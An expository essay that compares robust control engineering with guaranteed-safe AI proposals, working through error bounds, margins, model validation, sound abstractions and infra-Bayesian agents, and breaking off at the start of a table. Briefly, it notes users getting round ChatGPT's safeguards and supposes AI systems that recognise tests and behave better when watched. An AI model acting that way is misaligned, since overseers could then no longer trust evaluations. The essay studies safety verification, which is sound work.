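# Can robust control's guarantees carry over to world models for advanced AI?

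## What robust control guarantees and what guaranteed-safe AI proposes

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that deals with machines whose behaviour engineers know only approximately. Engineers use it to prove that a controller, the device or program that steers the machine, will work on every system within a stated distance of a mathematical model of the machine. Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals from the 2020s for proofs of much the same form about advanced AI systems, with a model of the world in place of the model of the machine.

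A proof of this kind assumes that the real system lies within the stated distance, and the proof itself cannot establish this. Engineers base the assumption on what they know about aircraft, motors and beams. The comparison between the two fields depends on whether anyone could justify a similar assumption for a model of the world. Working through one small guarantee in full makes it easier to see why.

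### Feedback and the uncertainty set

Most control systems rely on feedback. The system compares the signal it has to control with a desired value and computes a correction from the difference (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990), as a thermostat does with room temperature. To choose a good correction rule, an engineer needs a model of the machine, which the field calls the plant. The model differs from the plant because engineers idealise the real object into masses, resistors and rigid beams, write down the physical equations for this idealised version, and then simplify those equations until they can work with them. They design the controller on the simplified equations, but it has to run on the real object. *Feedback Control Theory* describes this step as always requiring a "leap of faith", which good methods make more manageable but never remove.

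Robust control assumes less about the real plant by replacing the single model with a set of models. The engineer starts with a best guess, called the nominal model, and defines an uncertainty set around it that is meant to contain every system the real plant might be. A controller is robust if a desired property holds for every system in the set. The usual property is stability, which means roughly that disturbances die away instead of growing. The guarantee is conditional on the real plant belonging to the set. If the plant lies outside it, the property may or may not hold.

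The set doesn't include probabilities. *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the example of a drone that will not crash as long as gusts peak below 35 mph. Such a guarantee may be more practical than one that first requires the probability of every possible gust. But the design is pessimistic, because it has to handle the worst member of the set even if that member hardly ever occurs.

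A controller that is optimal for the nominal model can still fail when the plant differs slightly from that model. *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals* (Parrilo, 2019) describes a result John Doyle published in 1978, which showed that with the state-of-the-art optimal design method of the time, an arbitrarily small change in the plant could make the controlled system unstable.

### One guarantee in full

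Take a machine whose condition is a single number x, say the deviation of a position from where it ought to be. Time runs in steps, and at each step the controller applies a correction u:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

The number a is a property of the machine. The engineer's best guess is a = 1.2, so that without any correction the deviation would grow by 20% a step. The controller is u = −1.1x. Putting it into the equation gives

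x(t+1) = (a − 1.1)·x(t)

and if a really is 1.2, each step leaves a tenth of the deviation.

Now suppose the engineer is sure only that a lies between 0.9 and 1.5, within 0.3 of the guess. The factor a − 1.1 then lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so the deviation shrinks by at least 60% a step whatever the true value of a. This is a small but complete robust-control proof, and its uncertainty set is the interval from 0.9 to 1.5.

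The design tolerates more error than the engineer required. The deviation dies out whenever a − 1.1 is strictly between −1 and 1, which means a is between 0.1 and 2.1. The controller therefore fails if the true value is 1.1 or more below the model's value of 1.2, or 0.9 or more above it. The margin is the smallest model error that would make the design fail, which here is 0.9.

### The small-gain condition

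When the error is a single unknown number, this calculation needs only school algebra. Real plants have errors that no single number can describe. Control theory handles those with the small-gain theorem, which also gives 0.9 in this simpler case.

Split the loop into a known part and an unknown part. The known part is the nominal machine with its controller, x(t+1) = 0.1·x(t) + w(t), where w is a push on the state. The unknown part is the error δ = a − 1.2, which turns the state back into a push, w = δ·x. The theorem needs to know how strongly the known part can amplify a push. A constant push makes the state settle where x = 0.1x + w, which is at w/0.9. A push that flips its sign at every step produces a state of size w/1.1, and every other rhythm lies in between. The peak gain is therefore 1/0.9, or about 1.11. In words, the condition for stability is that the size of the error times the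 peak gain of the known loop must be less than 1. In symbols, with Δ for the error and M for the known part:

‖Δ‖ · ‖M‖ < 1

In the example this becomes |δ| / 0.9 < 1, so |δ| < 0.9.

The version in Matni and Hsu's *A Whirlwind Tour of Robust Control* makes it easy to see why this works. A disturbance travels repeatedly round the loop through M and Δ, and each lap multiplies its size by at most ‖Δ‖·‖M‖. The total effect is the sum over all laps, which is finite if ‖Δ‖·‖M‖ is below 1, as in 1 + ½ + ¼ + …. The argument also holds when Δ is a dynamic process with memory rather than a number, as long as its size is bounded.

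NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, shows that the converse also holds. If the permitted errors reach beyond 1/‖M‖, at least one of them destabilises the loop, and the proof constructs it. Sometimes a simple gain combined with a time delay is enough. Engineers can then test the constructed error in a detailed simulation. The condition is therefore exact for the set as a whole, because it fails only when the set contains a system on which the controller fails. It can still be too strict for the real plant, because the set may contain systems that the real plant could never be.

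### An actuator that acts one step late

Suppose now that the engineer was right about a and wrong about something else. The actuator, the part that carries out the correction, acts one step late, so the correction at time t answers to the state at time t−1:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − 1.1·x(t−1)

A solution of the form x(t) = rᵗ requires r² − a·r + 1.1 = 0. The loop is stable only if both solutions for r are smaller than 1 in size. Their product is 1.1 for every a, so at least one is larger than 1 in size and the loop is always unstable. At a = 1.2 it oscillates with a period of about six and a half steps and grows by about 4.9% a step, or roughly elevenfold in 50 steps.

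The earlier proof is still valid, but it covers only machines of the form x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), and this machine's delay means it does not have that form. Allowing a wider range of values for a would not have helped, because no value of a reproduces the delay. Control engineers use the term "unmodelled dynamics" for behaviour of the real system that no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce. Johansson writes in *Control Theory and Practice* that models omit dynamics either because the engineer does not understand them or because the engineer wanted a simpler model.

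The small-gain theorem can handle the delay if the engineer thinks to include it. With a = 1.2, the late machine obeys

x(t+1) = 0.1·x(t) + 1.1·[x(t) − x(t−1)]

and the last term is the error, now a dynamic one. When the state barely changes from step to step, a stale correction is nearly as good as a fresh one and the error is close to zero. When the state flips its sign at every step, the term comes to 2.2 times the state. So the delay is an error of size up to 2.2. An uncertainty set large enough to contain it gives 2.2/0.9, about 2.4, where the condition demands a number below 1. The proof would have failed, as it should.

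A nominal model can leave out a delay if the error bound accounts for it. In *Multivariable Robust Control*, Schuster (2023) deliberately chooses a nominal model with no delay for a plant whose delay is uncertain, then looks for a bound on the relative error that covers the difference. In practice such a bound varies with frequency, because models tend to be good for slow movements and poor for fast ones. With a frequency-dependent bound on the delay error, a gentler controller, u = −0.5x, passes the small-gain test (the product peaks at 0.59), and the delayed machine is stable, with oscillations that shrink by about 29% a step. But a margin applies only to a particular kind of error, and a design can have a large margin against one kind and none against another. The same controller has a margin of only 0.3 against errors in a, so on a machine with no delay and a = 1.5, the deviation would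 never shrink.

In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese give a more physical example of the same problem, in which a motor turns a beam that the nominal model treats as rigid. Their first controller works very well on that model, but it is fast enough to make the real beam bend, and the loop becomes unstable once they add a single bending mode to the equations. To fix this, they keep the rigid model and enlarge the uncertainty set until it covers the bending. The first controller then fails the robustness test at frequencies between about 3 and 70 radians per second. A second controller passes, but covering the bending makes it far slower. They plot its response over 300 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds for the first.

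### A margin describes the design, an error bound describes the world

The guarantee in the worked example requires two numbers that come from different sources. The 0.9 is a margin, which anyone can compute from the nominal model and the controller alone. The 0.3 is an error bound, a claim that the true machine differs from the nominal model by no more than that amount. This bound cannot be calculated from the design and has to come from measurement, physics or experience with similar machines. The guarantee requires the error bound to be smaller than the margin.

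NASA's lecture compares two controllers for the same simple plant. The stated model error is 10% for slow signals and rises for faster ones. Both controllers are stable on the nominal model, but the slower one tolerates 3.3 times the stated error. The faster one reacts at frequencies where the model is less accurate and tolerates only 0.7 times the stated error, even though its phase margin (a traditional measure of how far a loop is from instability) looks comfortable at 76 degrees. NASA constructs an error within the stated bounds that makes the loop with the faster controller oscillate forever. The engineer can fix this during design by choosing the slower controller.

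In the late-actuator example, the margin was calculated correctly but the assumed bound on model error was false, so recalculating the margin more carefully would only have given 0.9 again. Engineers do design for larger margins, and this can help because the design can then absorb more error. But a larger margin is not evidence about how wrong the model is, so someone still has to determine whether the real error is small enough for the design to absorb.

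### The three components of guaranteed-safe AI

Control theorists had noticed that machine learning would face a similar question. In slides for a course on deployable machine learning, Parrilo asks how engineers will convince themselves that learned systems work, by theorems or by extensive simulation. Parrilo calculates that with 90,000 flights a day in the United States, a 99.9% success rate would mean 90 crashes a day.

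Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue for an answer closer to theorems. It is a position paper, and its authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their complaint about current practice is that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot bound how much of it remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, they note, and users got round its safeguards within a day. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, and they define a GS AI system as one whose guarantee comes from three components:

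- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The phrase "relative to the world model" makes this guarantee conditional in the same sense as before. The definition adds that the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many effects rather than too few. This requirement serves the same purpose as the control engineer's error bound.

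| Control pattern | Worked example | GS AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | u = −1.1x | The AI system |
| Nominal model and uncertainty set | a = 1.2, with every a from 0.9 to 1.5 | World model |
| Required property | The deviation dies out | Safety specification |
| Test for the whole set | Error size × peak gain < 1 | Verifier |
| Error bound | True a within 0.3 of 1.2, and no delay | The world model covers every relevant effect |

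The match is closer than a table of analogies suggests, because the worked example fits the formal version of the definition. In that version, the world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. This set, called a credal set, expresses what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which every distribution in the set is possible but none is assigned a probability. In the worked example, the world model takes the state x and the action u and returns every next state from 0.9x + u to 1.5x + u. This allows a to change from step to step, which the original set did not, but the proof still holds because the deviation shrinks by at least 60% at each step regardless. A specification might require that less than a thousandth of the deviation remains after ten steps. The verifier is then a line of arithmetic,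 since 0.4 to the tenth power is about one ten-thousandth.

A world model whose state is x alone also leaves out the actuator's delay, which matters to the specification. It cannot represent a machine that is still acting on the previous reading, so the verifier would have returned the same proof.

GS AI is also like robust control in that neither requires the controller to be produced in a particular way. The small-gain test applies to any linear controller, whether an engineer derived it or guessed it. Dalrymple and colleagues set no conditions on how developers train the AI system, which can be an uninterpretable neural network as long as the verifier can establish something about it or its individual outputs.

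The two fields differ most visibly in the form a guarantee may take. In robust control, stability either holds for the whole set or does not. A GS AI verifier may instead return an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges as computation increases. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), with ad hoc testing at level 1, and they count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. The scale grades the step from model to conclusion, so a proof can reach level 10 even if the world model is wrong. They grade world models separately.

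### The specification also needs formalising

Stability is easy for a control engineer to define, because it requires only that x go to zero, and x is already in the model. Performance is slightly harder to define. Doyle and colleagues' examples include keeping an airliner's vertical acceleration low enough for passenger comfort and keeping the moisture content of paper within limits. Both require holding a measurable signal below a set value. Low acceleration is not the same as comfort, but it is an adequate proxy because nobody expects an autopilot to search for ways to make passengers uncomfortable while keeping acceleration low.

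With a capable AI system, that last assumption is much less safe. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that writing specifications is routine in controller design, but say it becomes harder as AI systems work in more open settings. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who takes it and the world they act in. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. One could also use a measurable proxy for harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

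The paper offers a candidate definition of harm, under which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and an alternative event would have led to a better one. The definition is precise, but applying it requires someone to put a value on every outcome, choose the default, and provide a causal model of what would have happened otherwise. The paper calls the definition a starting point and says that implementing it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

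Two things make the task easier. A GS AI specification must be possible, at least in principle, to satisfy completely, so that a system that satisfies it has nothing further to optimize. And a requirement on a whole system can be simpler than requirements on its parts. For example, "the car does not collide with anything" is feasible to formalize, while nobody can formally define what it means for the car's vision software to classify every object correctly. But a large class of requirements, such as not giving harmful advice, involves people and consequences far from the machine. For stability, the engineer needed only a model of one number and how it changes. Checking a specification about harm requires a world model that includes the people who might be harmed and the ways harm could reach them, and someone has to bound the error of every part added for that purpose.

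## Where control engineers get their error bounds

In the worked example, the engineer was sure that *a* was between 0.9 and 1.5, and the proof did not depend on why the engineer was sure. Robust control generally takes its error bound as given in this way.

Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) made the need to state a bound hard to ignore by showing that optimal controllers can be fragile. These controllers have generous guaranteed margins when they can measure the plant's whole state, but lose the guarantee when they must estimate the state from noisy measurements.

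Over the next decade control theorists built the tools that start from a stated error bound, but Gevers points out in *Towards a joint design of identification and control?* that they developed these tools for models that did not come from data. System identification, which fits models to measurements, had developed separately and could not supply the bounds that robust control required. Gevers recalls Doyle sketching the steps of a robust design to a group of identification researchers and asking them, "Can you guys tell me how data can improve our designs in any way?" The gap later narrowed but did not close. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Robust Control from Coarse-Grained Identification* (2017) still describes classical robust control as design around fixed bounds, with only a few branches of the field linking identification to design.

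### Physics, datasheets and repeated tests

Much of what an engineer knows about a model's error comes from knowing what kind of machine it describes. Ben Recht gives some typical examples in Theory of Computing Report's *Small World Models* (2026). For an object falling without friction, Newton's laws supply the equation, and the engineer only has to measure the mass. For a small drone, the geometry gives the equations, and a ruler is enough to estimate the parameters if nobody needs high performance. Friction is harder to model because it can depend on the temperature and the floor, so the engineer runs the machine repeatedly and fits the coefficients to the results. In all of these cases, physics determines the form of the equations, and the engineer needs measurements only to estimate the parameters.

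*The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) describes the whole procedure for the motor of a small two-wheeled robot that balances upright. Electromagnetic theory implies a linear relation between the motor's voltage and its shaft angle, with two unknown parameters. The manufacturer's datasheets confirm that the motor is close to linear under its operating conditions. Given that form, tests at two frequencies would have been enough in principle. The engineers ran sixty, from 0 to 45 Hz, with the robot lying on its back because it cannot stand without a working controller. They then kept the motor's operation below 50 radians per second, about 8 Hz, well inside the tested range. The remaining misfit between model and measurement at each test frequency is direct evidence of the size of the model's error there.

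Physical reasoning can also be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. Bitmead's other main example is an Australian sugar mill, where rollers crush cane that falls through a chute. The engineers adjusted a flap at the bottom of the chute to control the torque on the rollers, reasoning that less cane would mean less torque. Models fitted to the mill's data repeatedly showed that the flap had almost no effect on torque. The engineers then switched off the feedback, moved the flap and watched for about eight minutes, and the torque did not change appreciably. The old controller had nevertheless worked adequately for years, because its corrections took effect slowly and indirectly through a second feedback loop. Years of acceptable operation were poor evidence for the model behind the controller, and an error bound around that model would have started from the wrong structure.

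### Bounds that vary with frequency

Engineers write a frequency-dependent bound as a weight, a curve giving the largest relative error they allow for at each frequency. To draw it, they can drive the machine with sine waves at a series of frequencies, compare its response with the model's, and place the curve above the largest discrepancies. The curve can rise steeply at high frequencies, so engineers can know very little about the machine's fast behaviour and still have a usable design, as long as the controller does little at those frequencies.

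A helicopter vibration damper in Bitmead's paper shows how narrow a useful model can be. The rotor shakes the aircraft at between 16.15 and 17.85 Hz. Engineers measured the damper's response at 21 frequencies and fitted a simple model that is accurate in timing across that band. It didn't need to predict much else. Gevers argues more generally that a model should be accurate where the control task requires it and can be poor elsewhere. Gevers also warns that a method chosen only because it gives accurate error bounds may produce a model whose errors, although correctly stated, fall at the frequencies where the controller can least tolerate them.

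Measurements determine only part of the curve. There are no data above the highest test frequency, and the tests would miss a narrow resonance between two test frequencies. Engineers have to fill these gaps with knowledge of the machine, for example that it has too much damping to resonate sharply.

### Conventional margins

Designers cover some errors with standard stability margins instead of giving each error its own curve. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the feedback can change before the loop becomes unstable, and 6 dB means a factor of two. The phase margin is how much further the feedback signal can lag before the loop becomes unstable, measured in degrees of a cycle. For piloted aircraft, engineers commonly quote 6 dB and 45 degrees. For launch vehicles, a NASA technical bulletin gives 6 dB and 30 degrees as current best practice for rigid-body motion.

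*Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes the US military specification for flight control, which says the slack is for errors in the mathematical model and its data, and for changes in the aircraft's behaviour caused by weather, manufacturing tolerances, ageing and wear. It also covers mechanics' mistakes in calibration and adjustment, such as a badly adjusted linkage, which nobody models with an equation. The same figures apply to many different aircraft, so they cannot be estimates of any one aircraft's model error.

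The controller from the worked example would pass as a good design by these conventions. At a = 1.2, its correction can double from 1.1x to 2.2x before the loop stops being stable, which is the conventional 6 dB gain margin. Its phase margin is about 51 degrees. But the late actuator still makes the loop unstable, because a delay of one step adds a lag of about 59 degrees at the frequency where the phase margin is measured. A delay of half a step would have added about 30 degrees and left the loop stable. Conventional margins therefore do protect against errors that nobody thought of, provided those errors are not too large and affect the loop roughly as a change of gain or a lag would.

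Errors in several places at once are harder to cover. Under the specification that Lehtomaki and colleagues quote, engineers vary one feedback path while holding the others at their nominal values. But in a real aircraft, a change in speed or altitude changes how effective all the control surfaces are at the same time. Lehtomaki and colleagues construct a two-loop system whose stability plot, read in the usual way, suggests an unlimited upward gain margin and a phase margin of 106 degrees. A slight error in how the two loops affect each other can still make the system unstable.

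### Finite data need an assumption made beforehand

Engineers can't get the bound from measurements alone, without relying on physics or convention. Suppose an engineer gives a stable machine one unit push and records its response for ten steps with a perfect sensor. The ten recorded numbers put no limit on the eleventh or any later one. The machine could echo the push a thousand steps later, and the recording would be the same.

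To get a bound, the engineer has to assume that responses die out at some minimum rate. Write h(k) for the response k steps after the push, and assume that its size is at most M·ρ⁻ᵏ, where M limits the overall strength of the response and ρ, a number above 1, sets how fast it fades. If the recording covers k = 0 to 9, the unrecorded remainder can add up to at most

M·ρ⁻⁹ / (ρ − 1)

With M = 1, this is about 0.002 if ρ = 2, meaning the limit halves at every step, and about 91 if ρ = 1.01. The same ten measurements are consistent with either figure, so the choice between them depends entirely on what the engineer knows about the machine from other sources.

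*Control oriented system identification* (Helmicki, Jacobson and Nett, 1991) puts identification into this worst-case form. The engineer must supply a lower limit on the plant's stability, an upper limit on a certain gain, and an upper limit on the noise in advance. The stability and gain limits serve the same purpose as ρ and M. Together they also restrict how much the response can change between test frequencies, since a machine whose responses fade quickly cannot have a very sharp resonance. The noise limit is needed because real sensors are imperfect. Helmicki and colleagues describe this prior information as minimal, and it is modest for many machines, but it has to come from outside the experiment.

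Dahleh and Tsitsiklis (1995), in *Fundamental limitations and Capabilities of Robust Identification and Adaptive Control*, report a more general result. The engineer first chooses a set of plants that the real one might be. An experiment then rules out every plant that could not have produced the recorded output with a disturbance no larger than δ. The diameter of the remaining set, which is the greatest distance between any two plants in it, measures the remaining uncertainty. Dahleh and Tsitsiklis proved that as experiments become very long, the smallest diameter the engineer can achieve is either 2δ or infinite, depending on the initial set. If that set is too broad, no amount of data will give a finite bound.

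Even in the favourable case, the experiments may have to be impractically long, because the required length can grow exponentially with the length of the plant's response. Dahleh and Tsitsiklis add that the uncertainty estimates then available tended to be too conservative to use in robust control. They also caution that "worst-case" in this literature means the worst case under the prior assumptions, not for the actual plant, and engineers generally cannot verify those assumptions.

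These difficulties contributed to a dispute about "hard" and "soft" bounds. A hard bound allows no exceptions as long as its assumptions are true, while a soft bound is a confidence interval. Gevers came to think the dispute was misguided, because a loop that is stable with probability 0.99 is just as acceptable as one whose "guaranteed" stability depends on error bounds that engineers can't always check. Gevers seems right that such a guarantee is conditional, but whether 0.99 is good enough depends on how serious a failure would be, and a failure is more serious in an airliner than in a paper machine.

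Soft bounds also require prior assumptions. According to Gevers, classical identification could supply soft bounds only if the family of models being fitted contained the true plant, with none of its dynamics left out. In 1992 Goodwin, Gevers and Ninness reduced the required assumptions by treating omitted dynamics as random and estimating their typical size from the data, but the engineer still had to choose the form of the probability distribution.

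### Data can refute an uncertainty set but cannot confirm it

Engineers who cannot derive an error bound from data alone can still use data to check one. Smith and Doyle in 1992, and Poolla and colleagues in 1994, developed this kind of check for robust control and called it model validation. The nominal model and the error bound define a set of systems, and the engineer checks whether any system in the set, with noise inside an assumed bound, could have produced the measurements. If none could, the set is wrong, but finding one that could does not prove the set right. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) applies the idea to models of patients' blood pressure under anaesthesia and connects it to the philosophical principle that observations can show a theory to be false but can never prove it true.

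Three observations of the scalar machine can show how this works. We again assume that a lies between 0.9 and 1.5 and that the actuator acts without delay, and we allow a disturbance of up to 0.05 at each step. In reality, a is 1.2 and the actuator acts one step late.

| State now | Correction | State one step later | Values of a that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 2.36 | 1.155 to 1.205 |
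| 1.00 | −1.10 | 1.20 | 2.25 to 2.35 |

The observations with no correction are all consistent with the assumed set, and together they narrow a to between 1.19 and 1.205. But a late actuator has no effect when there is no correction to deliver, so these observations can't reveal a delay. The engineer could collect a million of them and determine a almost exactly, and they would all still be consistent with a set that leaves out the delay.

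The observation with the correction switched on is enough to refute the set. If the actuator had acted without delay, the next state would have been at most 0.45, but it was 1.20 because the correction had not yet arrived.

The refutation does not show which assumption was false. The engineer could still assume that the actuator responds promptly and allow disturbances of up to 0.8, and the model would again fit all three observations. Under this repaired model, the original controller would keep the deviation within about 1.33 in the long run, but on the real machine the oscillation grows without limit. Further tests would show that the repair was wrong, but only after someone had run the controller on the machine.

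Something similar happened at the sugar mill. The engineers fitted their first model to data collected under the old, slow controller. The faster controller they designed from it performed badly, because the model was poor outside the very low frequencies at which the old controller had worked. They rejected a second design after a trial, but the trial produced data at the frequencies they needed, and the third controller succeeded. They then stopped using the earlier data. Changing the controller had changed which facts about the mill mattered, so measurements adequate for one design were misleading for the next.

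Engineers can test the prior assumptions too, with the same limitation. Chen, Nett and Fan (1995), in *Worst case system identification in H∞*, offer a method for becoming more confident that the assumed information "is not invalid", but passing such a test doesn't prove the assumptions true. Bitmead concludes more generally that guarantees belong to theory, because only deduction can deliver certainty. In practice, engineers generally cannot verify a proof's premises without incontrovertible knowledge of the system, including the disturbances that affect it during data collection and later operation.

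### What makes engineers' bounds credible

Engineers have good reasons to rely on many bounds they cannot prove. The most basic is that the plant changes little, so a motor tested on Monday is very nearly the same motor on Friday. Where a plant does vary, it helps if the variation repeats. At the sugar mill, each variety of cane disturbed the process for 5 to 15 minutes, so the engineers could see the full range of disturbances in a little over twelve hours of data. An open environment can produce changes with no precedent in the data, and the section on open environments covers whether any bound can hold there.

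A motor also does not choose its behaviour. The robust-control proof covers the worst system in the uncertainty set, but no one selects that system to defeat the controller, and a motor cannot recognise a test and behave better as a result. People can, and perhaps some AI systems can too. A plant that does this could pass every validation experiment and still lie outside the uncertainty set, as the section on strategic actors discusses.

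Lehtomaki and colleagues note that a model is reasonable only for inputs within a certain range of size and speed, beyond which the real system may behave very differently. They complain that modellers rarely state this range, since nothing in systems theory requires it. But an engineer who knows the range can often enforce it by limiting load, speed or altitude. The case for confining guarantees to engineered domains depends on how far designers of AI systems can do the same.

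Cheap tests let engineers look for errors in many places. Sixty runs of a toy robot's motor cost little. Bitmead contrasts this with a jet-engine combustor whose data were expensive, so researchers reused a small set of recordings as they revised their hypotheses. The recordings contained three distinct frequencies, just enough to fit the revised model's six parameters. The sections on high dimension and on learning a bound from data discuss models with far more parameters.

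Finally, any failure of the plant during tests has to be survivable. The robot lay on its back while engineers measured its motor, and the mill went on crushing cane after two controllers performed disappointingly. If the first sign that an error bound is wrong could be a catastrophe, engineers cannot find the right bound by trying controllers and replacing those that fail. They need grounds for the bound before the system runs. A later section considers what they could still claim without such grounds.

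## The case that a conservative world model is enough

Proponents of GS AI accept that no world model will match the world exactly. They argue that a model can be vague about almost everything and still support a proof, as long as what happens falls within what the model allows. Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the position paper, makes this case in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her example is a model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50. The claim can be true without being exact, and it is enough for a rule against overheating. An exact forecast would also require complete data on the starting conditions, while a claim that some variable stays under a limit often does not.

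### Sound without being exact

A sound over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If nothing the model allows is harmful, then nothing the real system does is harmful. The interval from 0.9 to 1.5 was a sound over-approximation of the machine with a = 1.2 and a prompt actuator, but not of the machine with the late actuator.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal version, which they call a sound abstraction. Let the real system run for one step from any state, and describe the result in the model's coarser terms. The model, starting from the coarse description of the same state, has to allow that result. In symbols, f is the real system's dynamics, a translates each real state into one or more states of the model, and g is the model's dynamics. The condition, with each side read from left to right, is

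f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

On the left side, we step and then translate; on the right, we translate first. The sign ⪯ means the right side allows everything the left side allows.

For example, a tank's temperature x, in degrees above room temperature, might follow x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + h(t), where the heating h can be anything from 0 to 4 degrees a step. The model has only two states, "below 50" and "50 or above", and one rule for the first, that a tank below 50 stays below 50. The rule meets the condition because a tank below 50 will be below 0.9·50 + 4 = 49 one step later. A tank that starts below 50 therefore never reaches 50, even though the model leaves out almost everything about the tank.

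Now suppose the engineer can vouch only for a heating limit of 6 degrees. From 49.9 the tank might then reach about 50.9, so a sound model has to allow the step to "50 or above". The proof fails, even though the real tank is as safe as before. Underestimating the limit is worse. If the heater can deliver 6 degrees but the engineer believes the limit is 4, the proof succeeds and the tank can overheat. A sound model therefore needs a true bound, even if it is imprecise.

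Ammann's most ambitious example is a guarantee that a virus cannot infect people. She argues that it is enough to pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. Each check involves a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts this drawback. She was responding to a critic who had argued that nobody could predict a virus's virulence without simulating a whole human body at the molecular level. Ammann agrees that predicting how often a patient will cough would require such a simulation, but argues that ruling out infection would not.

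She grants that the wider system she builds on this idea is beyond current capabilities, but the example shows how much a conservative model can shrink a problem. Someone still has to establish that the list of surface proteins is complete for everyone and that the calculation never misses a pair that would let the virus in. Both are error bounds, though on something far smaller than a human body.

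In her defence of GS AI, Ammann writes that sound guarantees need accuracy "first and foremost", but the definition of GS AI requires conservative over-approximation only "if feasible". A system could therefore qualify as GS AI even if its world model left out something the real world can do, and the argument from soundness would not apply to that system.

### Sets of behaviours and sets of probabilities

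People are especially hard to over-approximate usefully. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would itself be a human-level AI. They instead propose nondeterminism in the computer science sense. The modeller lists what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification against every item on the list. For a self-driving car, the list might let a pedestrian at the kerb wait, walk or run. The proof then doesn't depend on a model of how pedestrians choose, but the car has to be safe in all three cases.

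Unlike a bare list, a credal set retains whatever statistics the modeller has, because it consists of every probability distribution consistent with the evidence. Suppose an AI system runs a power grid on which demand may surge in the next hour. From past records, the modeller can put the probability of a surge, q, between 0.1 and 0.4, but has no reason to favour any value in that range. The system can reroute power, with a 2% risk of a blackout if demand stays normal and 12% if it surges, or start a reserve generator, with risks of 5% and 6% respectively. The overall risk of a blackout is 0.02 + 0.10q for rerouting and 0.05 + 0.01q for the generator.

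| Action | Lower probability of a blackout (q = 0.1) | Upper probability of a blackout (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute power | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Start the reserve generator | 5.1% | 5.4% |

If the specification caps the risk at 5.5%, the verifier approves the generator and rejects rerouting. Yet rerouting is safer whenever q is below one third, which is most of the range. A planner who took the midpoint, q = 0.25, would reroute, at a risk of 4.5% compared with 5.25% for the generator. The worst-case rule gives up that advantage for a limit that holds across the whole range. But if q is really 0.6, outside that range, the generator's risk is 5.6%, which is over the cap, and nothing in the calculation would reveal it.

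Infra-Bayesianism extends this idea to agents that learn. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* credits the theory to Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, and both Ammann and the position paper cite it as a way to include in a world model uncertainty that has no probabilities assigned to it. The theory is meant to address a weakness in ordinary Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner holds a set of precise hypotheses and shifts weight among them as evidence arrives. Its strongest guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be true. In the real world none of them will be, because no computer can hold a complete description of a world that includes the computer, so the learner can become confident and wrong.

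An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a whole set of distributions, such as "it never rains two days running, and otherwise anything may happen". The weather can fit this hypothesis even if it is too complicated for the agent to describe. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result over the set. In the full theory, each member of the set assigns a payoff f the value λ·E[f] + b, where λ is a weight and b carries forward the value of possibilities that observation has since ruled out. Tracking λ and b keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan.

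Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind, for small problems in which the situation never changes. In one test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an adversary might reset both probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, even if the first keeps paying more, because the second guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the allowed range would pull the same arm.

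The two approaches differed more clearly in another test. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gives a reward more often also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent started with the belief that 1% were, its catastrophe rate was 65%. The rate was 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent, which didn't estimate how likely a risky world was, and also 4% for a Bayesian agent with the correct starting belief. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it a median of 39.6 points short of the best policy, compared with 0.4 for a well-calibrated Bayesian agent.

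In both tests, the researchers gave the agent the correct range of possible worlds in advance. Infra-Bayesianism replaces the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly true with the weaker assumption that some set contains the truth. This helps because a set can contain a world that nobody could describe in full. But someone still has to justify the weaker assumption, as in robust control.

### Six levels of world model

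Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model in levels, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The table lists their levels with the closest thing each has to an error bound.

| Level | World model | Closest thing to an error bound |
|---|---|---|
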